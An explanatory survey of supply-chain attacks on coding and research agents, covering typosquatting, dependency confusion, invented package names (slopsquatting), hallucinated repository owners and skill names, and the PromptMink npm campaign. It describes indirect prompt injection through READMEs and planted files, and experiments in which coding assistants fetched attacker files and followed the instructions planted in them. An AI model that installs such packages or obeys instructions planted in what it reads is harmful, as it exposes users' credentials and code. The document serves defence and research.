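# Malicious packages, poisoned documentation and manipulated search results as attacks on coding and research agents

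## How packages are installed, and attacks on installation before agents (2016–2022)

Most software contains a lot of code that its developers did not write. This code comes in packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people have published in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Developers fetch packages by giving a one-line command to a program called a package manager. Python's package manager is pip, and the usual one for JavaScript is also called npm.

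Coding agents now run such commands too. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that runs the model's commands, sets its permissions and determines when to ask a person. A coding agent installs software and follows setup instructions, while a research agent searches the web and acts on what it finds. Both depend on text and code that strangers publish, so an attacker who controls a package, a page of documentation or a few search results can steer an agent without tampering with the agent itself.

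Between 2016 and 2022, when people still typed install commands or wrote the scripts that ran them, researchers and attackers found two ways to make a machine fetch the wrong package. Both work on agents almost unchanged.

### From a name to running code

The command `pip install requests` asks for a popular Python library that fetches web pages. pip looks up the name in PyPI and receives a list of the files published under it. The command gives no version, so pip takes the newest release that fits the machine. It then reads which other packages `requests` needs (its dependencies) and looks up each of those in the same way. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, so a command that names one package may install dozens.

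Projects usually list their dependencies in a file, often without fixing the versions. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues explain in *Small World with High Risks* (2019) that each entry in npm gives either one exact version or a range, such as anything newer than a certain release. With a range, the same project can install different code on different machines, or on the same machine at different times. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. However, security fixes then don't arrive until somebody regenerates the file, and Zimmermann and colleagues observed that developers often prefer to receive updates.

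A downloaded package can run code during installation, through an install script, or when a program first imports it. *Typosquatting package managers* (Tschacher, 2016) describes how installation could run code in the three ecosystems Tschacher attacked: pip ran the package's `setup.py` file, npm offered hooks that run a command before or after installation, and Ruby's package manager, gem, could be made to run code while building a native extension. Python packages in the prebuilt wheel format have no `setup.py` step, so any hostile code in them runs only after import.

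In both cases the code runs with the permissions of whoever started it. On a developer's machine, that usually means access to source code, passwords in environment variables, and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, did not sandbox third-party packages, so any of them could read the file system and use the network.

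According to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. This openness is much of the reason the registries grew as they did.

### What an agent changes

A developer who sets up an unfamiliar project reads its README, the introductory text file, and copies the install command from it. A coding agent does the same work in a loop. The model calls the harness to open the README and dependency files, then uses their text to write an install command. The harness runs the command, either at once or after a person approves it, and returns the output so the model can deal with any errors. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested agents with a one-sentence request to set up a project and import its main module as a check, which could trigger both install-time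 and import-time code. They point out that the agent's process inherits the developer's whole environment, including cloud credentials.

A research agent runs a different loop. The model turns a question into search queries, and a search tool returns results, each with an address, a title and a snippet. The model chooses some of them, the harness fetches the full pages, and the model either searches again or writes its answer. An attacker must first get a page into the search results and then persuade the model with its content. If the answer recommends a package or command, an error in the research can lead to malicious software being installed on someone's machine.

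Both loops are open to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to a model in material that it reads during its task, such as a web page, a code comment or a document. The attack relies on the model treating these instructions as if they came from the user, which can happen because the model receives the user's request and the fetched page as the same kind of text. A poisoned setup instruction is harder to classify, because the user wants the agent to follow the install line in a README, and the attacker needs to change only what that line installs.

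Bagmar and Saraf say every installed package should be *intended*, *authentic* and *safe*. A package is intended if its name is the one the developer needs and not a lookalike. It is authentic if it comes from a trusted package source and not from an attacker's server. They define safe narrowly, to mean that the requested version has no known, unpatched vulnerability. Pip will complete an install that fails all three criteria, because it compares nothing with the developer's intention.

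These properties miss one important case, a malicious release of a genuine package. In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of `eslint-scope`, a widely used npm package. An installation in the first hours, before anyone published a warning, would have passed all three tests, because the package had the right name, came from the right registry and had no known vulnerability. The properties are still a good guide to the attacks of 2016 to 2022, most of which targeted the name or the source.

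### Typosquatting

Typosquatting is registering a package name that people easily mistake for a known one. Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues (2020) write in *SpellBound* that attackers usually aim to capture some of the popular package's installs. The attack breaks the first property, that the requested name is the intended one. It requires no technical flaw in the registry, which serves whichever package has the requested name.

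The idea came from squatters who had long registered misspellings of famous web addresses. To test whether it would work for package managers, Nikolai Tschacher, then writing his bachelor's thesis, uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems over several months in 2015 and 2016. Some of their names were misspellings he thought up, and others came from an algorithm based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one word into another. The third and most productive source was names such as `urllib2`, a module that came with Python and so had no entry in PyPI. People who tried to install it had typed the name correctly but did not realize they already had it.

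Each package contained a small program that ran at installation. It sent the operating system, the time and the user's rights to a university server, and printed a warning that the user had probably installed the wrong package.

Some figures from this experiment have changed in later accounts. Bagmar and Saraf cite 45,334 installations in two weeks. Tschacher counted 45,334 web requests from 17,289 distinct IP addresses, and attributed the difference mainly to pip running `setup.py` twice. PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) reports that the two phases of collection lasted roughly two months in total. The two-week figure probably comes from `urllib2` alone, which had 3,929 unique installations in almost that time. At least 43.6% of the hosts ran the program with administrative rights, which both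 the blog post's summary and *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) round up to half.

Counting IP addresses gives only a rough estimate of the number of victims, since many machines can share an address and some of the traffic came from automated mirrors. The results were also very uneven. Thousands of people installed packages with a handful of well-chosen names, but most invented misspellings caught few. The average package had 92 installations, with a standard deviation of 433, and `urllib2` alone accounted for about a fifth of the total.

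Tschacher found a way to choose effective package names. His program also collected past pip commands from the command histories of the machines it reached, and 1,454 hosts sent theirs. He then searched these commands for names that did not exist in PyPI. Users had tried to install `git` on 90 hosts and `scikit`, a shortened form of `scikit-learn`, on 89. An attacker who registered such names would reach more machines, collect more histories and find more names, so Tschacher called the attack wormable. Edge reports that Tschacher successfully used some of the collected names in his second phase, and that PyPI's operators asked him to remove the history collection from his program.

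The method matters more for what came later than the misspellings do, because an attacker who can observe which wrong names people use does not have to guess them. Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist (package hallucination), and this produces many wrong names that an attacker can observe.

### Dependency confusion

The second attack, dependency confusion, makes a package manager install an attacker's package in place of one with the same name from another source. This can happen at the many companies that keep their internal packages on a private server and take everything else from the public registry.

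In Python, the opening for attack is the extra index, a second package source that a command or file adds to the default registry. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how Python's installers treat multiple sources, describes how pip chooses a file. Pip lists all files under the requested name from every configured source. If the project has recorded hashes (short fingerprints computed from files' contents), pip removes files that do not match one. It also removes files made for other platforms or Python versions. It then takes the best remaining match, whichever source it came from.

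Suppose a company keeps version 1.2 of an internal billing library on its own server. Its developers' machines use PyPI as the default registry and the company's server as an extra index, and the project file lists the library without a version. An attacker learns the library's name and publishes version 99.0 of a package with the same name on PyPI. At the next install, pip finds both packages. The project has recorded no hashes and both packages are compatible with the machine, so pip chooses the attacker's because its version number is higher. The attacker's code then runs inside the company, even though the developer typed the correct command and the company's server was working normally.

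Restricting the version in the project file would not reliably prevent this attack. If the file allows only versions from 1.2 up to but not including 2.0, 99.0 is excluded, but the attacker can publish a 1.99. If it allows only 1.2, the attacker can publish a 1.2 too, and the procedure Stufft describes does not favor the company's copy. Recording the hash of the company's package does prevent the attack, because the attacker cannot produce a different file with the same hash.

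Pooling sources also puts public packages at risk. An attacker who gets his own server added as an extra index can offer an impossibly high version of a well-known public package there. Bagmar and Saraf did this in one of their tests, using a fake version 99.0.0 of the testing tool `pytest`.

npm works differently, because it asks one configured registry for each name. There the confusion arises when a machine lacks the setting that points to the company's registry and so asks the public one, or when the company's registry itself passes requests on. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) warns in particular against internal registries that merge their own list of versions with the public list for the same name, which recreates pip's behaviour on the server. It also describes a slower variant: a company deletes an internal package it no longer needs, the internal registry starts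 to fetch that name from the public one, and whoever registers it there gains access to every system that still asks for it.

Alex Birsan, a security researcher, showed in February 2021 how common these conditions were. He found the names of private packages in GitHub repositories, in forums and above all in JavaScript files on companies' public websites, where build tools had copied internal dependency lists. He then published more than 200 packages under such names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. According to The Stack's *Security researcher hacks Apple, Google, Microsoft, after compromising upstream software packages*, his code ran inside more than 35 companies, most of them with over 1,000 employees. The code reported back through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up each other's addresses, and he logged these queries on a name server he had set up.

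Birsan had labelled his packages as security research, but build systems still installed them. Shopify's build system installed one of his Ruby packages and tried to run its code within a few hours of the upload. A package he put on npm in August 2020 ran on several machines inside Apple's network and earned him $30,000. Willison (2021) reported that his rewards totalled more than $130,000. Willison also noted that pip's extra-index option checks both the public and private registries and installs the highest version.

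Brian Fox of Sonatype, a company that sells supply-chain security, had already pointed out in 2017 that anyone who learned the name of an internal package could register it publicly with a very high version number and expect build systems to prefer it. A Microsoft employee quoted by The Stack said his company was still exposed because its .NET package manager queried all sources in parallel, and its teams had not pinned their dependencies to specific versions because they wanted to receive patches automatically. Preferring the newest version is a sensible way to get security fixes quickly, but it also lets an attacker's version 99.0 in just as fast.

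A less benign case affected PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, at the end of 2022. PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds from its own package source, which users install from alongside PyPI. The nightly builds depended on a package named `torchtriton`, which existed only at PyTorch's source until an attacker claimed the name on PyPI. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip received the attacker's package.

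PyTorch published its report on 31 December, the day after it learned of the attack. The package contained a program that read the machine's environment variables, the user's SSH keys and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. The program ran when somebody imported the `triton` package, which PyTorch does not do by default, rather than at installation. Users of the stable releases were not affected. Bagmar and Saraf write that the attack took data from anyone who ran the standard install, which is too broad on PyTorch's account.

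Accounts differ on why pip chose the wrong copy. PyTorch's report attributes this to PyPI taking precedence over other sources. According to Stufft's description, pip gives no source precedence and chooses the best match. Protect AI, a security vendor, says the attacker gave the package a higher version number than PyTorch's own, which would fit Stufft's description. PyTorch's report does not mention version numbers.

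### Dependencies that nobody chose

Hardly anyone affected by the `torchtriton` attack probably typed that name, because the package was installed as a dependency of another one. Most packages on most machines are installed this way. Zimmermann and colleagues studied these dependencies in npm, using data on 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers up to April 2018. They defined a package's *implicitly trusted packages* as all its direct and indirect dependencies, and its implicitly trusted maintainers as everyone with the right to publish any of those dependencies. An average npm package implicitly trusted 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

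Direct dependencies explain little of this. Their average number rose only from 1.3 in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, while the total including indirect ones climbed to about 80, because each dependency brings its own. JavaScript programmers also add to the total by often publishing packages of only a few lines. Express, a popular JavaScript web framework, depended on 47 other packages, while the core of Spring, a comparable Java framework, depended on ten.

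The same graph also shows which packages and maintainers would give an attacker the widest reach. The five most influential packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others. There were 391 maintainers whose packages each affected more than 10,000 others, and 20 well-chosen maintainers could together reach more than half the registry. These numbers describe potential reach, because a malicious release spreads only to installs that accept the new version, and a project with a lock file keeps the old one until somebody updates it. The counts are also eight years old and cover only npm, so they may not describe the registries today.

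A user who enters a command to install one package therefore agrees to run code from about 80 packages, controlled by some 40 people whose names never appear on the screen.

### What defenders relied on

In 2016, Tschacher proposed the most direct remedy, which was for package managers not to run a package's code during installation. He also suggested that registries watch for new names similar to popular ones, and that they search their logs for nonexistent packages that many people try to install and block those names. In 2017, PyPI began to refuse new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, which would have stopped `urllib2`. Linux distributions had long avoided most of the trouble by having people vet each package before release. Edge considered this effective, but also thought it was the bureaucracy that open registries existed to avoid.

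Advice on preventing dependency confusion was mostly about configuration. GitHub told npm users to put internal packages under a scope, a prefix such as a company's name that only one account may publish under, and to tie that scope to the internal registry. It also told companies to claim the same scope on the *public* registry, even if they published nothing there, because an attacker could otherwise claim it. This advice was still relevant in May 2026, when Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) described packages under scopes that mirrored companies' real internal ones. PyTorch took a similar precaution after its own incident. It renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name.

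Some vendors changed their defaults. Microsoft (2021) made its hosted package service block public versions of private packages unless a customer allowed them. Pipenv, another Python installer, replaced unrestricted extra indexes with a rule that ties a package to a named source (Pipenv, *Package Indexes*). pip was slower to change. Stufft proposed that it stop with an error whenever a package name appeared at several sources that had not declared themselves to be the same project, but three years later the proposal still had only provisional status. He observed that the existing protections all required users to take extra steps, so most users would remain exposed.

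Checks on the packages themselves were less thorough. The command `npm audit` compared a project's dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities, so it could not recognise malware that nobody had reported yet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, at the time of their study, it checked only direct dependencies. They estimated that vetting the 1,500 most depended-upon packages would cut the average number of unvetted packages that an install brought in by a factor of ten, though every new release would need vetting too.

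Bagmar and Saraf argue that the lack of checks had been survivable largely because developers happen to glance habitually at a command before running it, and may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar server address. A coding agent reads the instruction and runs the command itself, often with approval switched off, so the developer no longer looks at the command first.

The argument is plausible, but the older cases suggest that the glance protected less than one might hope. It can catch a typosquat or a strange address, but it could not have caught Birsan's attack, because the command named the right package and the package manager made the substitution afterwards. Nobody was looking when Shopify's build system fetched his code. In a discussion of *PEP 708* on a Python forum, participants considered whether pip should list the packages and ask before installing, as some other tools do,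 with an option to skip the question. One of them replied that letting people skip it would remove any protection that depended on somebody reading the list.

No one measured how many bad installs the habit prevented, either. Tschacher's server received reports only from machines where the installation went ahead, so his data did not include people who noticed the misspelling and stopped.

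## Package names that language models invent (2023–2026)

Tschacher had to collect people's command histories to learn which nonexistent packages they tried to install. An attacker who targets users of language models can find such names more easily, by asking a model programming questions and checking which of the packages it recommends are missing from the registry. Many people ask the same few models similar questions, so some of them will probably receive the same invented name.

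### An empty package with thousands of downloads

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Lanyado, 2024) describes the first well-known test of this idea. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 recommended at least one nonexistent package for almost 30% of 457 questions. He then asked four models a much larger set of how-to questions covering five programming languages. One of the Python package names they invented was `huggingface-cli`.

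The invented package name, `huggingface-cli`, was the name of a real command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tool came with a package called `huggingface_hub`, and PyPI had no package named `huggingface-cli` until Lanyado uploaded an empty one. He also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners rather than people. After three months, he counted more than 30,000 downloads of the first package that he considered authentic. Several large companies used or recommended it in their repositories, including Alibaba, which had put the wrong install command in the README of a research project.

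The count is evidence that many machines requested the name, but not that language models were the reason. People who knew the tool could easily have guessed that the package had the same name, just as people typed `urllib2` in 2016. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news summary of the experiment, reports a lower count, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it is unclear whether generated code caused them.

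Lanyado also tested whether models repeat the package names they invent. He took 20 questions that had produced a nonexistent package and asked each model every question 100 times. The repetition rate ranged from 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model. He found 215 invented names that all four models had produced.

According to *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for the attack in April 2025, in a conversation about the logs of failed lookups that Tschacher had wanted registries to search. Anyone who saw these logs would know which invented names were most worth registering.

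### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of invented package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers compared each package name with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

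Of the models' 2.23 million references to packages, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. On average, this rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 distinct package names.

These percentages depend on how the researchers extracted the names. Only 7% of the output contained an install command. Import statements were not a reliable substitute, because they name modules, which often have different names from the packages that provide them. The researchers therefore also asked each model, twice per sample, which packages the code or the task required. Most of the references they counted probably came from these answers, so 5.2% is not the share of install commands that would have failed.

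To test whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never came back. An attacker can run the same test and keep only the names that recur consistently.

This stability also makes the problem hard to fix by reducing the randomness of a model's output. A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to a probability. The researchers restricted this choice to the more probable tokens, expecting to lower the rate of invented names, but it rose slightly. In many cases, the invented name seems to be the model's most likely answer.

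Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model each, so an attacker who registers one of them reaches only that model's users.

### Five newer models

Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and collected 199,840 answers in April 2026. The fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions.

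The main change is how he decided that a package did not exist. The earlier versions used lists of package names from 2025, which lacked anything published since. For the new version, he checked each name on the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all the checks agreed. He also compared each existing package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted the name as invented if the package was published after the answer.

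Churilov reports the percentage of package references that were invented (the share of mentions) and the percentage of answers that contained at least one invented reference (the share of answers).

| Model | Invented, share of mentions | Invented, share of answers | Refusals and answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
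| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate as a share of package mentions but the lowest as a share of answers. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Those answers mention no packages, so they lower the share of answers without affecting the share of mentions.

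Measured by mentions, all five models fall between the best commercial model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is no worse than the others. Churilov concludes that the range has narrowed but newer models have not improved on the best older ones.

The newer rates are not exactly comparable with those from 2024, even though both studies used the same prompts. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues had also asked the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data, which would lower those models' rates. All five newer models invented more names in Python than in JavaScript, whereas the 2024 models had done worse in JavaScript.

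The lower rates also apply only to models of this class. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of their Python package references were invented. Counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. One model with 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of the packages it named.

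### Why 127 shared names became 104

Names that every model invents are the most useful to an attacker, because a single registration reaches the users of several providers. Churilov first reported 127 such names and has since revised the count to 104.

The old figure was wrong, since his stored data gave 139 names, 121 for PyPI and 18 for npm. He removed 26 of the PyPI names because they had appeared only in correct import statements. The old method could count a module name as an invented package if it differed from the package's name, as with `sklearn`, a module provided by the package `scikit-learn`. He also removed three names of packages that had existed all along, one that came from a text extraction error, and three whose status he could not settle, which left 88 for PyPI. Two of the npm names also belonged to existing packages, which left 16.

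Removing the import names makes the measurement more accurate, but these names can still cause harm. A person or agent who runs the code without the package installed gets an error containing the module's name, and may then try to install a package with that name. Churilov partly accounts for this by keeping any name that a model used at least once in an install command.

Attackers can't register all of the 104 names. Four of the npm names are in a scope that belongs to an organization, so nobody else can publish under them. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on his earlier list open to registration, but did not say which. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of an existing package, so many of them look much like the misspellings that typosquatters have used since 2016.

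### Do attackers register these names?

Churilov had intended to keep his list private. On 29 April 2026, he sent it to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that analyzes packages for malware. The next day he uploaded it to his public code repository by mistake. He noticed in July, but the list could still be accessed in the repository's history and in an open archive until November.

The mistake created a natural experiment on whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. Churilov compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching the two groups by frequency and length. In about six months, people registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones.

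This is weak evidence that publication is safe. With so few names, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The open archive had 20 downloads, so few people may have seen the list.

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one said he was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so some of those may also have been malicious.

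At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before Churilov ran his prompts. He calls such names natural targets, because models go on suggesting them after the registries have removed the packages. However, npm now holds 13 of the 23 with placeholder packages, so no one else can use them. The original attackers also may not have taken the names from a language model, since an ordinary typosquatter could have picked the same misspelling.

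### How often a request would meet a registered name

The share of requests that are dangerous is very different from the 3.63% rate, according to a calculation with Churilov's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5.

If developers sent the model 10,000 coding requests like those in the study, its answers would mention packages about 7,600 times. About 275 of those mentions (3.63%) would be of invented packages. They would appear in about 234 answers (2.34%), because some answers contain more than one.

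Nobody has registered most of these names, so attempts to install them fail. If people had registered 1.1% of the names, and these were as common in the answers as the rest, between two and three of the 10,000 answers, or about one in 3,900, would name a recently registered package. The rate would be about one in 100,000 for the one package known to have contained malware.

An attacker would favor the names that models invent most often. The 104 names that all five models invented are less than 5% of the distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of the mentions. On average, each appeared about once in 7,700 answers. At that rate, a single name would appear in about 130 answers a day from a service that handles a million such requests daily. Churilov's sweep cost about $1,160 in model fees, and uploading a package is free.

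These figures estimate how often an invented name would appear, not how often anyone would install a package by that name. The study's prompts deliberately covered a wide range of topics, so real requests could produce more or fewer invented names.

### Agents that can look a name up

The models in these studies answered from memory. A coding agent can search the web or the registry before installing a package, and can try another name if the installation fails. Churilov left agents out of his study for this reason, noting that retrieval could eliminate invented names.

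In *Slopsquatting*, the security company Trend Micro tested several coding agents and a setup that validates package names through MCP, a protocol for connecting models to outside tools. According to the company's summary, agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, and Cursor with this validation, help to reduce invented names but do not eliminate them.

Bagmar and Saraf got a more reassuring result in one of their controls, where every model they tested inferred the right package name for Celery, a long-established Python library for running background jobs. But an old and popular package is an easy case because its name appears many times in models' training data.

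*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a project's age matters in a related attack, which it calls HalluSquatting. The study covers code repositories on GitHub, where an address consists of an owner's name and a project's name. Users often give an agent only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the owner. If the model invents an owner, an attacker can register that account, create a project under it and wait for agents to download it.

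Researchers asked six models for the command to download each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model and repository. The repository address was wrong in 0.9% of answers about five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% of answers about ten popular projects from 2025. The models had probably never seen most of the newer projects in training. In 27% of the answers about newer projects, the invented owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered that name.

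Searching the web largely solved the problem, but agents did not always search. In Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of addresses were correct when the agent had searched first and 0.9% when it had not. It skipped the search in about a third of these runs. Whether it searched depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong addresses in this agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs and gave a wrong address every time it did not search.

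The wording of the request also mattered, but it affected different models in opposite ways. When users told the agent to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When they asked it to print the clone command, Gemini searched in 2% and Sonnet in 49%. A user therefore cannot rely on phrasing to make an agent safe. The models tested date mostly from 2025, and newer ones may search more consistently.

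Spira and colleagues also tested the whole attack. They registered the most frequently invented address for one popular project and put a harmless imitation of an attack there. They then asked six coding assistants to download the project, with 20 trials for each test. The assistants fetched the researchers' files in 35% to 100% of trials. They also followed the instructions planted in those files in 20% to 65% of all trials, depending on the assistant and the type of attack. No assistant refused because of what the files contained.

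The researchers found a similar weakness in agent skills, which are shareable folders of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. ClawHub, a public store of skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw, gives each skill a title for people to read and a separate name for installation. When the researchers asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills by their titles, it produced an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts. This could happen even if the model knew of the skill, because the title often differed from the installation name or the model dropped a word from it.

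Looking the skill up did not fully prevent the attack either. OpenClaw sometimes searched the store and installed the top result, and an attacker could publish a skill designed to outrank the genuine one.

These experiments tested repositories and skills, so the percentages do not apply to packages. PyPI and npm package names usually do not include an owner that the model would have to guess. The effect of age probably does apply, since Spracklen and colleagues also found that models invented names more often for recent topics.

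### An invented name that agents copied

An agent can request a package that does not exist without inventing the name itself. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced one such name, `react-codeshift`, through GitHub. The name combines `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code.

In October 2025, somebody added 47 skills written by a language model to a public repository, apparently without reviewing them. At least two told agents to run `react-codeshift` with npx, an npm command that downloads a package if necessary and runs its program. Other people made copies of the repository, including a version in Japanese, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories.

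Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because mirrors and scanners fetch every new package. Such downloads usually stop after that, but this package kept getting one to four a day.

Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but he published figures for only five days after the first, and npm's download counts do not distinguish an agent from a person following the same instructions or a slow scanner. The case is stronger evidence of how an invented name spreads, because a single model's mistake ended up in hundreds of repositories, where agents running on any model could read it.

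Churilov's rates measure how often models invent names, but here the agent only had to copy one from instructions it had reason to trust. A model that invents fewer names could still copy such a name. An attacker can also write a skill that makes models invent names more often (covered in the section on skills).

### Remedies inside the model

Developers have tried several ways to stop models inventing package names. One is to retrieve information about real packages and add it to the prompt. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the comparison of eight models, found that this reduced the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Another is to have the model check its own answer. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama, the exception, called most names valid, and self-checking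 reduced its rate only from 26.28% to 25.51%.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead prevents the model from writing a package name that is not on a list. A model scores every possible token before choosing the next one. Once the model begins a package name in an install command, PackMonitor checks whether the name would still match the beginning of at least one name on the list after adding each possible token. If not, it sets that token's score to minus infinity so the model cannot choose it.

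Suppose the list contains only `requests`, `rich` and `flask`, and the model has written `pip install r`. It can continue with `equests` or `ich`, but not with `eact`. It also cannot end the name with a space yet, because `r` is not on the list. Once it has written `requests`, it can only end the name.

PyPI has more than 700,000 packages, so building these rules for every answer would be slow. PackMonitor instead converts the package list once into a reusable structure that records every permitted continuation. Liu and colleagues report that PackMonitor reduced the rate of invented packages to zero on all five models they tested and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds to each answer.

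The result of zero follows from the design, because the model can only write names from the list. The model can still choose the wrong package, because when it cannot complete an invented name it must finish with a real one, which may do something else. The method also requires access to the model's token scores, so it suits model providers and people who run open models better than customers of a commercial service. It acts only on install commands, so it does not cover names that the model writes elsewhere, such as in a project's dependency file.

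Unlearning changes the model itself, through further training that makes it less likely to produce particular outputs. Churilov describes a 2026 method by Spracklen and three co-authors that uses the registry to label the package names a model produces as valid or invented, then trains the model to suppress the invented ones. The benefit would not depend on the software around the model.

Both methods treat any registered name as valid, so an attacker can get around them by registering an invented name early enough. If the attacker registers it before PackMonitor's list is made, the list includes the package and the model can recommend it. If the attacker registers it before unlearning begins, the name is labelled valid and the training does not suppress it. Spracklen et al. call this oracle poisoning. Churilov's figures suggest that it would affect about 1% of invented names after six months,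 though an attacker would presumably choose the names that models invent most often.

Whether an existence check keeps out the attacker's package therefore depends on its timing. If an agent looks up a name immediately before installing it, the lookup rejects only unregistered names, which the package manager could not have installed anyway, and accepts the attacker's package. A list of packages made before the attacker registered the name excludes that package, but also every genuine package published since. To distinguish the two, the registry or the harness has to consider something other than existence, such as a package's age, its publisher or whether somebody has approved it.

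## Malicious packages aimed at agents and their users (2025–2026)

Registering a package name that a model invented works as an attack only if a model invents the same name again. Since August 2025, attackers have also used more dependable methods. Some published working packages with documentation that could persuade a coding agent to choose them. Others imitated agent tools, or built an add-on for one, to reach the people who use agents. Several took over packages that developers already trusted.

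The agent's role varies between attacks. It may have chosen or installed the malicious package, or it may only have been the target, because its login details and settings are worth stealing or changing. In one attack, the malware ran the victims' own agents to search for files. Making agents choose packages more carefully would therefore prevent only the attacks in which the agent chose the package.

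### Packages written to appeal to agents

The best-documented attempt to attract agents is PromptMink, a campaign named by the security company ReversingLabs. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) traced it through 60 packages and more than 300 versions, almost all on npm, over seven months.

The packages came in two layers. The outer packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code. Each listed many dependencies, most of them popular and harmless, along with a few that the attackers had written. These inner packages held the malicious code, often next to functions copied from the popular packages they imitated.

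Dividing the work this way let the attackers replace an inner package that had been removed, while the outer one kept its name and whatever reputation it had gained. In September 2025 they published an inner package, `@hash-validator/v2`, and soon afterwards an outer one, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, which began to depend on it in version 1.0.2. npm removed the inner package on 7 October. The same day, the attackers published identical code as `@validate-sdk/v2`, and then updated the outer package to depend on it. They swapped the malicious dependency of another outer package in the same way on 20 November, when the security company JFrog published a report on part of the campaign.

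The early malicious code searched the current folder and its subfolders for `.env` and `.json` files, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and sent them to the attackers. Later versions added the attackers' SSH key to the machine to let them log in remotely, and from March 2026 the code also copied whole projects. Pezo describes the theft as part of functions that the package offered to other programs, so it would have happened when a program used the package, not during installation.

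The attackers also tried several ways to hide the code. They first scrambled the JavaScript, but scanners still caught it. In February 2026 they packed it into a program file with a copy of Node.js, which increased the package from about 5 kilobytes to 85 megabytes. A file that size is conspicuous in a package that claims to check data, and a month later they switched to smaller programs compiled from Rust. Compiled code is harder to inspect, both for people and for coding agents that read a package's files before using it.

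Pezo thinks coding agents may have been the real targets. He points to the number of packages and to the praise in their READMEs for how well each one did its job, which might attract a model looking for a package that fits its task. He also notes that an attacker can test such a README in advance by giving an agent a typical task, checking whether it picks the package, and rewriting the README until it does. This is much harder to do with human developers.

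This is an inference, with no direct evidence that the attackers ran such tests. A detailed README also appeals to people. The attackers had also used a language model to write much of their material, and one README still contained the model's question about whether to obfuscate the README as well. A model asked to document a package might produce long, enthusiastic text for any reader.

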